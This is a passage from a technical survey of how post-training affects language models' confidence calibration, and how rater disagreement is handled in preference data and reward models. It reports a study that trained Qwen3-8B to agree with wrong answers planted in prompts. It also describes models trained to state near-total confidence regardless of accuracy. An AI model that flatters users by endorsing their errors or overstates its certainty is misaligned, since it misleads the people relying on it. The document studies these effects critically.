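Post-training made all three signals worse on average, but stated confidence was already poor in the base models. Only one option in four is right, so a model that stated 100% for every option would have an ECE of 0.75. The post-trained models' ECE of 0.61 with the template implies an average stated confidence of up to 86%. This result doesn't directly contradict Tian and colleagues, because here the models had to rate options they would never have chosen themselves.

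The high ratings may depend on who appears to have given the answer. To test this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's message, by an average of 15.8 points for the probability of "true", 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. The effect varied widely between models. The difference in stated percentages was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

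They call this an "ownership bias". To reduce it without retraining, they suggest copying the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. With this framing, ECE was lower by 9.8 points for the probability of "true", 17.9 points for percentages and 26.1 points for phrases.

For percentages and phrases, ECE fell by almost as much as average confidence. Lowering confidence in every option would have the same effect when three quarters of the options are wrong. In ordinary use, people ask about the answer the model chose, and with the template the models chose correctly on 58% to 83% of the questions. If a model states 90% confidence in its chosen answers and 80% of them are right, lowering its confidence by 27 points would turn 10 points of overconfidence into 17 points of underconfidence. Anyone using the remedy should first test it on answers their model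 actually gives, measuring AUROC as well as ECE.

### Separating preference training from the other stages

Most released chat models have been through several stages of post-training, so isolating the effect of preference training requires a copy of the model from just before that stage.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage, Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version after SFT, and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This is direct evidence that a preference stage can damage calibration that SFT has left mostly intact, at least when confidence is measured by agreement among samples. However, the evidence comes from a single DPO run. Other settings might cause a much larger or smaller loss of calibration, since sharpening depends on the penalty weight β and the preference data.

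A related study, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), finds that SFT also has an effect. The researchers told models to choose between options at random with given probabilities, and compared the choices over 200 calls with those probabilities. They measured the difference using total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move between options to make the two distributions match, so 0 is a perfect match.

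For OLMo 2, a model whose developers released versions from every stage, the average distance increased each time:

| Stage | Distance from the requested distribution | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | |
| After SFT | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 | 0.031 |

SFT and DPO therefore contributed about equally. The distance also rose from 0.20 in the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 0.45 in the post-trained version, which according to public descriptions went through SFT without RLHF. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the increase. Qwen2.5-Coder is a Qwen2.5 base model pretrained further on a very large amount of text, and its distance was 0.17, slightly better than the original base model's 0.20. The instruction-tuned version had a distance of 0.54.

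Jang and colleagues also varied the strength of the tuning while keeping the prompt fixed. They took the difference between the weights of the tuned model and those of the base model, and added a fraction α of it to the base:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

An α of 0 gives the base model, and an α of 1 gives the tuned one. For OLMo 2 with SFT, the distance rose from 0.24 at α = 0 to 0.32 at α = 1, and reached 0.41 at α = 1.25, which is beyond the tuning the developers applied. The probability of the model's top option rose from 0.40 in the base model to 0.55 in the tuned one, so SFT can concentrate a model's choices without any preference data.

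When GPT-4o was asked to pick A 70% of the time and B 30%, it picked A in all 200 calls. This test doesn't measure calibration, because the request has no right answer, but it is relevant because some methods estimate confidence from how often a model repeats an answer. If post-training has a similar effect on factual questions, those methods will overstate the model's confidence. GPT-4o could still write out the 70–30 split correctly, though that is fairly easy when the numbers are in the prompt. On survey questions, where the prompt didn't give the numbers, asking for the distribution directly gave less than half the error of combining many separate answers. This gives some support to Tian and colleagues' approach of asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

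Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, held the data constant and varied the training method. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it for 1,600 steps with SFT, DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. They trained and tested on the same seven tasks. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for open-ended questions, the probability that the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

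| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues say in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. But ECE fell under all three methods, and AUROC was slightly higher after GRPO and 2 points lower after DPO. They attribute the fall in ECE under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays too high. SFT did far better than GRPO and DPO on the same data. This may be partly because the data included the question "Is this answer correct?", so SFT trained the model directly on the confidence signal used in the test. The training data also came from tasks with known answers, so the study compares training objectives more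 than it tests learning from raters.

The experiment also shows that overconfidence can make a confidence threshold less useful. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in an answer fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to 31%, because most confidence values were close to 0 or 1. With the SFT model, the share increased from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the model looked up documents.

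Preference training is therefore a plausible cause of part of the loss, but the evidence doesn't support a general estimate of how much. The effect of SFT seems to depend on the data and the measure. SFT left the Mistral model fairly well calibrated and improved Qwen3-4B's calibration, but it reduced the spread of OLMo 2's choices. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis in which Zhu and colleagues identify instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration.

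### Stated confidence before and after PPO

Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence before and after preference training. They trained SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO and asked each model for a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answers. The models answered six sets of questions, once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning.

Leng and colleagues first tested existing models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The SFT models' confidence scores varied fairly widely, while the versions trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave high scores. For their own models, they conclude that PPO led to higher ECE and lower AUROC than SFT.

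Their figures don't support that conclusion for Llama3-8B. ECE fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons, while AUROC rose in six and fell in six. On GSM8K with direct answers, ECE rose from 0.861 to 0.884, but on CommonsenseQA it fell from 0.208 to 0.173. Mistral-7B changed very little on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. ECE rose in five of those six comparisons, but never by more than 1.4 points. The table has no error bars to show whether differences that small could be chance.

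A rough estimate of the model's average confidence helps explain the mixed results. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives the average confidence. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, this comes to 92.6% before PPO and 93.7% after it. By the same estimate, the Llama model's stated confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, by about 1 point on average, as Leng and colleagues expected. But ECE usually fell because accuracy rose more, by about 4 points on average.

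The more telling result comes from a control variant. The ordinary PPO run used prompts that never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had no confidence scores to reward. In the variant, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and the same uncorrected reward model rated the whole reply. The table shows, in order, Llama3-8B's direct answers after SFT, ordinary PPO, and PPO with confidence requests.

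| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12%, 11%, 10% | 0.861, 0.884, 0.895 | 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 | 98%, 99%, 100% |
| SciQ | 87%, 91%, 90% | 0.093, 0.068, 0.096 | 0.61, 0.65, 0.50 | 97%, 98%, 100% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72%, 76%, 77% | 0.208, 0.173, 0.222 | 0.59, 0.58, 0.51 | 93%, 94%, 100% |
| TruthfulQA | 41%, 47%, 44% | 0.461, 0.425, 0.548 | 0.55, 0.54, 0.52 | 87%, 89%, 99% |
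| Object counting | 48%, 49%, 50% | 0.505, 0.508, 0.497 | 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 | 99%, 100%, 100% |
| Professional knowledge | 48%, 50%, 50% | 0.431, 0.408, 0.495 | 0.52, 0.49, 0.50 | 91%, 91%, 100% |

When training included requests to state confidence, the model came to state almost complete confidence in nearly everything. Across both answering styles, AUROC was lower than after SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons, and ECE was higher in nine of the 12. One would expect this from a reward model that scores "Confidence: 9" above "Confidence: 2" whatever the answer. The result also suggests that ordinary preference training damages numerical confidence less than it could, because so few training replies state confidence as a number.

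After SFT, Llama3-8B's stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.51 to 0.65), so PPO had little to damage. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC was about 0.6 with either answering style, before and after ordinary PPO. Xie and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85 on the same question set using the probabilities of five released post-trained models. Those models are different and mostly newer, so the gap isn't all due to using probabilities instead of stated confidence. But probabilities can still be useful for finding errors after post-training, even when they are too high overall.

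### Training a model to agree with wrong answers

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether rewarding sycophancy damages calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, giving it 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, deducting 1 point for contradicting it and giving 0.2 points for hedging. A second reward added up to 0.5 points for words that express certainty. After 750 training steps, Sahoo measured calibration on 1,000 MMLU questions, using the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters.

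ECE was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for a version trained with SFT on correct trivia answers, and 0.103 for the sycophantic version. The increase of 0.006 over the starting model was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and accuracy barely changed. Sahoo acknowledges this and uses "collapse" in the title to describe where the trend might lead, but a difference this small gives no reason to expect a collapse.

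The result also doesn't show that sycophancy training is harmless. The 95% intervals for ECE are about 5 points wide, so the test could easily have missed a change of a point or two. The training also rewarded the model's written replies to users, while the test measured letter probabilities on questions that contained no user opinion. A model could learn to agree with users in confident language without its letter probabilities changing much. Sahoo reports that the starting model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and suggests that its earlier instruction tuning made it resistant. But Sahoo also describes the starting model as having only raw pretrained weights. If it had already been post-trained, it may have lost some calibration before the experiment began.

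Sahoo also fitted a correction to each model's probabilities, using 200 questions with known answers. ECE on the other 800 fell to 0.060 for the starting model, 0.037 for the SFT model and 0.042 for the sycophantic model. Sahoo attributes the gap between the SFT and sycophantic models to lasting damage from the sycophancy reward. That explanation is doubtful, because after the correction the sycophantic model was better calibrated than the starting model, which had no such reward.

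### Current frontier models

There is less evidence on the most capable models. Without published calibration figures, readers have to rely on developers' descriptions and tests of related behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report published with the model in July, describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. It also reports that Opus 5 makes up factual claims slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. This could happen if Opus 5 declines fewer questions, because extra attempts add wrong answers as well as right ones. Anthropic still uses crowdworkers' choices between answers to improve its models, but the card describes the finished model, so its findings can't be traced to that part of the training.

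An independent benchmark, AA-Omniscience, measures how often models give wrong answers when they could decline. It has 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. The total runs from −100 to 100. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of 2p − 1, so a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

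Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13 (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). The other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. By April 2026, the Artificial Analysis leaderboard had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33 and GPT-5.5 third with 20. By the autumn, it had GPT-6 Astra first with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

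The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so readers can work out the percentage of wrong answers for models whose accuracy is also public.

| Model | Score | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | about 37% | about 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | about 24% | about 9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5, mostly because it got more questions right. On the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining about 73% of the time, compared with about 86% for GPT-5.5. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, GPT-5.5 gives wrong answers more often than its peers and declines to answer less often.

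Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate. It is easy to misread because a model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in the autumn results, at 1%, because it almost always declined when it would otherwise have been wrong.

The benchmark doesn't measure calibration either, because it doesn't record the model's confidence in each answer. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on about 74% of the questions it attempted, but that figure alone can't show whether it was overconfident. Outsiders also can't test how preference training contributed, because the developers have not released versions of these models from before that stage.

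## What happens to rater disagreement in preference data

Raters who compare the same two answers often pick different ones. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. How developers turn these splits into training labels affects how large a score gap the reward model learns between the two answers. Splits could also indicate when a model should be less sure of an answer, but only if the raters disagree about facts, and they usually seem to disagree about something else.

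### Why raters disagree

Some disagreements happen because a rater skims an answer and misses a sentence, and a second look would change her vote. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues in which researchers comparing summaries agreed 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the summaries. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of them may have deferred to a colleague, but much of the gain probably came from catching mistakes.

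Raters also differ in what they know. If one of ten raters is a pharmacist and the question is about drug doses, her vote should count for more than the others'. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) mentions a form of majority voting that weights each rater's vote by estimated reliability.

Raters who agree on every fact can still disagree when a prompt is ambiguous. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia in its wider form dates from 1963, so either year can be right. Collecting more votes won't resolve the disagreement, and a good answer would give both dates.

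Other disagreements come from taste, such as whether an answer should be short or use bullet points, or from values, such as whether the model should have answered at all. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* and found that men rated the same responses 18% less toxic than women did. Collecting more ratings would measure that difference more precisely but would not remove it. The developer has to decide whose judgement to follow, or train more than one model.

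Of all these splits, only a dispute about whether a claim is true is evidence of doubt about the claim, and even then the share of votes is not the probability that it is true. Suppose ten raters split 6 to 4 in favour of a claim that had an even chance of being true beforehand. If they judge independently and each is right with probability r, the odds that the claim is true are

$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = \Big(\frac{r}{1-r}\Big)^{6-4}$$

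If each rater's accuracy r is 0.6, the claim has a 69% chance of being true, and if r is 0.8, it has a 94% chance. If the raters are guessing, the split is no evidence either way. If nine of them are right 55% of the time and the tenth, who voted with the minority, is right 95% of the time, the majority's claim has only about a 9% chance of being true. Real raters are also not independent. Experiments by Hosking and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone or a good argument for a misconception can mislead many of them in the same direction.

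### Recording a 6-to-4 split

Preference datasets rarely say why raters disagreed, so developers usually apply one rule to every split.

| Rule | What the data contain | Score gap that minimises the loss on this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One win for the favourite | No limit |
| All votes pooled | Six wins and four losses | About 0.41 |
| Filtering | Nothing | None, because the pair has no loss |

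When six of ten raters prefer one response to another, majority voting gives the pair the same label as if all ten had agreed. The Bradley-Terry loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, and at a gap of 3 it is only 0.05. If all ten votes are kept, the average loss per vote is lowest where σ(gap) = 0.6, which gives a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At a gap of 3, the average loss is 1.25, so training narrows the gap.

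Filtering out samples with high rater disagreement removes doubtful factual questions along with matters of taste. The reward model then has to score answers to those questions by generalising from pairs that raters found easy. The original public release of HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, left out such samples, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Majority labels are more common than filtering. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) says that typical datasets collapse several annotators' votes into one label even where the annotators disagreed.

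A reward model doesn't memorise each pair, so in practice its training depends on the average label over many similar pairs. Suppose that for every pair of a certain kind, 60% of all possible raters prefer the more detailed answer, and the developer hires a few raters per pair and keeps the majority label.

| Raters per pair | Pairs in which the majority picks the detailed answer | Gap the reward model learns |
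|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.71 |

Under majority voting, adding raters makes the reward model more decisive even though opinion is still split 60–40. This is a distortion when the raters are judging a matter of taste. But if they are judging a fact, and each is independently right 60% of the time, the middle column shows the chance that the majority is right. Majority voting is then appropriate, and pooling the votes would reduce accuracy.

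Pooling doesn't preserve uncertainty in the policy either. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.41 is enough to move the policy from an even split between the two answers to 98% on the preferred one.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' ratings for two datasets whose developers had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could call a tie or rate one answer slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. After setting aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, the researchers found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

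They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
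| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 14% | 24% |

At most a quarter of the disagreements involve errors, a category that also includes garbled outputs. A dataset's overall level of disagreement is therefore a poor guide to how many of its answers are factually doubtful. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the answers, without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table also omits errors that every annotator missed, because those produce no disagreement.

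### Reward models on disputed pairs

A reward model could in principle learn which kinds of answers divide people and give those answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training several reward models from Llama 3 8B. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined scores rated the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. When each answer was strongly preferred by some annotators, the gap was 1.34 points, or 85% of the gap on agreed pairs. The gap was 0.86 points for pairs that most annotators considered a tie.

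The researchers also tested whether a small gap predicted that a pair was disputed. AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, across their own Bradley-Terry and regression models and two large released reward models.

Training on every vote didn't help the Bradley-Terry model find disputed pairs in MultiPref, where its AUROC stayed below 0.5. The average probability it assigned to the response it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. Both drops correspond to roughly halving the score gap between the two responses. Halving every gap has the same effect on the policy as doubling β, so the extra votes here mainly added caution on all pairs, whether or not raters agreed.

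Their alternative predicts a spread of judgements. The reward for each answer is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (here not the logistic function), and the difference between two answers, A and B, has

$$\text{mean } \mu_A-\mu_B, \qquad \text{variance } \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

The correlation ρ allows for annotators who judge similar answers alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Suppose the mean difference is 1. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of annotators prefer A and almost none prefer B. If the standard deviation is 3, the model predicts 57% for A, 31% for B and the rest tied. A mild preference that everyone shares and a strong one that divides people can't be distinguished from a single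 score.

This model picked the preferred answer about as accurately as the ordinary ones, and its AUROC for finding disputed pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It also outperformed distributional preference learning, an earlier method of the same type. A classifier that predicts the full range of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are improvements, but they are weak signals for deciding which individual pairs to trust.

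Many developers now use language models instead of people as judges, and the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested had the same problem. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 74% of disputed pairs and 73% of agreed ones. In a separate test on underspecified prompts, a judge's scores averaged 8.5 out of 10 for answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 for answers that asked what the user meant, so a model trained on such scores would learn to ask less often.

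*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that models match human ratings less well where people disagree. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with human scores was 0.43 over 500 comparisons and 0.25 over the 60% of them with the most disagreement. Part of that drop is unavoidable because human scores on those items are less consistent.

### Agreement and factual accuracy in summaries

Gooding and Mansoor studied which pairs are most useful for training. They used human comparisons of Reddit post summaries to build four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest rater agreement, those with the lowest, a set spread across all levels of agreement, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

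The reward model trained on the spread-out set was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was the least accurate. The researchers then compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Consistency means the summary matches the facts in its source.

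| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor report that the random set and the spread-out set had nearly the same mix of agreement, but the correlation with consistency was 0.69 for the random set and 0.35 for the spread-out one. A difference that large between two similar sets suggests that the choice of pairs, or chance in training, matters a great deal. This weakens the evidence that a reward model learns the most about factual accuracy from pairs that raters agree on, though that would make sense if raters agree when one summary contains an obvious mistake. The poor result for the low-agreement set is more convincing, because that set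 came last on every criterion.

They also used the reward models to train a small summariser. The spread-out set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst, measured by word overlap with reference summaries, which is a weak indicator of factual accuracy.

### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice produces a winner even if the rater would have been happy with either answer. Chua and colleagues instead asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each answer was acceptable. The study used 107 prompts about local questions of religion, language and work, each with three answers written by different language models. Three participants judged each prompt.

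Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the three participants, so keeping only the top answer would discard another that most participants accepted. For 41% of prompts, two or more answers tied for first.

The 79% figure follows almost entirely from how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore doesn't show that participants agreed on particular alternatives, although their written reasons for accepting some of the discarded answers were sensible.

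The study is better evidence about the questions that developers ask raters. When each pair gets one forced vote, developers can't tell whether the rater thought both answers were fine or thought the rejected one was wrong. That distinction matters a lot in factual training, because only the second judgment is a reason to make the rejected answer less likely.

### Training on the votes themselves

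The simplest way to keep disagreement is a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. Using soft labels in DPO gives a method called conservative DPO. If p̂ is the share for the favourite and h is β times the change in the policy's log-odds between the two answers, its loss on a pair is

$$-\hat p\,\log\sigma(h) - (1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-h)$$

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different loss:

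$$-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,h\big)$$

The factor 2p̂ − 1 is 1 for a unanimous pair, 0.2 for a 6-to-4 split and 0 for an even one, so disputed pairs have less influence. On everyday planning tasks, this method's answers beat GPT-4's 72% of the time, compared with 66% for ordinary DPO and 36% for conservative DPO. An AI rater, PaLM 2-L, provided the labels and also judged the results.

The weighted loss scores better than conservative DPO but is worse at preserving doubt. On a pair that raters split 6 to 4, conservative DPO stops increasing h at 0.41. The weighted loss keeps falling as h grows, so with enough training it still pushes the policy towards certainty, only more slowly.

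Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared soft and majority labels in reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B. After training on MultiPref, soft labels gave a better Brier score on one benchmark (0.236 against 0.295). On RewardBench, majority labels gave the better score (0.194 against 0.209) and were also 4 points more accurate. These scores measure how well a reward model predicts preferences, not facts. Soft labels had a clearer advantage when the researchers trained a policy with PPO. With majority labels, the policy's reward soon began to rise while a stronger reward model scored its answers lower. This problem was less pronounced with soft labels.

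They also point out that when a model predicts a spread, votes alone can't determine its scale, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. To set the scale, they add labels for whether each answer meets a low and a high standard of quality. With these labels, accuracy on RewardBench after training on MultiPref rose from 73% to as much as 82%. But the labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek V4, so some of the gain may come from what those models had already learned.

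Soft labels need enough votes to be accurate. If opinion is split 60–40, three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time. In an image-labelling test, *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) found that when each image had only a few votes, training on the individual votes in turn worked better than training on their average. With many votes, the two methods did equally well.

**Per-rater models.** Another approach predicts each rater's choices separately. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes training one classifier per annotator and combining their predictions by majority vote, so the individual predictions remain available until the vote. Most results so far come from text classification. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which studies Arabic comments that might be sexist, finds that soft labels and per-annotator outputs changed which annotations a model matched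 more than how many. The soft-label models were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at finding disputed comments, with AUROC higher by 0.01 to 0.08.

Per-rater models require data on who cast each vote. For data without that information, Halpern and colleagues train a small group of reward models so that the share of models favouring an answer matches the share of raters who did. For a 6-to-4 split, three of five equally weighted reward models would favour the more popular answer. On four datasets, groups of two to four reward models matched the votes better than any single reward model that always picks the majority's choice. This is a weak comparison, because such a model predicts 100% support for every favourite, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 60%. The researchers stress that infinitely many mixtures of opinion produce the same vote shares. Matching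 a 6-to-4 split therefore doesn't show whether ten people were unsure or two camps were certain.

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling rater disagreement in DPO across seven language models. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. It also kept about three ratings for each prompt and response instead of one, so part of the benefit may come from the extra data.

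### Noise, information and factual confidence

Some evidence supports treating disagreement as noise. Researchers agreed with each other 95% of the time after discussion, and Gooding and Mansoor got a poor reward model from low-agreement pairs. On questions with a right answer, a majority of independent raters is also more reliable than a single rater. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues the opposite for data with genuine uncertainty, where it treats the spread of annotations as the correct target, not an imperfect estimate of one. The causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found support this view for most preference data, since a preference for shorter answers, for example, isn't a mistake that better annotators would avoid.

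Even real differences in taste are noise when the goal is to learn which answers are true. If raters split 6 to 4 over a correct answer because of its length, a soft label reduces that answer's advantage just as it would if they doubted the claim. Keeping the votes serves people with minority tastes, but it may not help the model learn about its own errors. For that, developers would have to ask raters separately whether each answer is correct, how sure they are and whether they checked.

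The word "calibrated" can hide this difference. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model calibrated if its answers follow the distribution of views in a population. If 30% of people believed a myth, a model calibrated in that sense would repeat it 30% of the time. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats calibration against the majority label and capturing disagreement as independent abilities. In its example, annotators split 60–40 on an item. A model that gives the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, because the majority label counts as correct, but it misses the disagreement completely.

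Apparently no study has measured whether keeping rater disagreement in preference labels improves a language model's calibration on factual questions. The studies above measured predicted votes, win rates, toxicity or summary quality. There is some reason to expect a benefit, because keeping disagreement shrinks score gaps, and smaller gaps sharpen the policy less. But if the gaps shrink about equally everywhere, as they did on MultiPref, a larger β would have the same effect.

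## What is lost when many preferences are pooled into one score

Even when developers keep every vote in their preference data, a reward model combines the votes into a single score for each answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses as implicit rules for combining people's preferences. The rule behind the Bradley-Terry loss counts how often an answer wins and ignores how much each comparison matters to the rater. It can therefore rank a confident error above a hedged answer even when some raters have noticed the error and consider it serious.

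### The voting rule in Bradley-Terry training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The rater's identity is one example, and so is the standard she was applying. They prove that when such context varies, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against all the answers in a set 𝒜:

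$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here P(a ≻ b) is the share of all raters' comparisons in which a beats b, and an answer counts as tying with itself. The theorem is that one answer scores higher than another if and only if its Borda count is higher.

A short calculation shows why. Where the loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each answer's score r(a) is zero, which gives

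$$\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The left side grows with r(a), so an answer with more wins needs a higher score. The totals have to match, but the prediction for any single pair can be wrong.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real preference training doesn't meet these conditions, so the exact Borda ranking is an idealisation, although the loss is the same.

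Borda count also differs from average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it averages each rater's percentile ranking of an answer, whereas average benefit averages how much the answer is worth to each rater. In their example, most users of a college admissions assistant come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A few users need that information to afford college. Borda count favours the majority's mild preference, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out.

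The researchers identify one condition under which the two rankings agree. The scores rank answers by average benefit if hidden context only adds random variation to each answer's value, with the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Small slips of attention might meet this condition, but an error that only experts notice doesn't, because it changes how people value only the answer that contains it.

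### Five voters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Borda winner loses to another option by majority vote. Two voters rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Under the Borda count, an option gets a point each time a voter prefers it to another option. Red wins with seven points to blue's six, although three of the five voters prefer blue to red.

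| | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 of 5 | – | 3 of 5 | 6 |
| Green | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | – | 2 |

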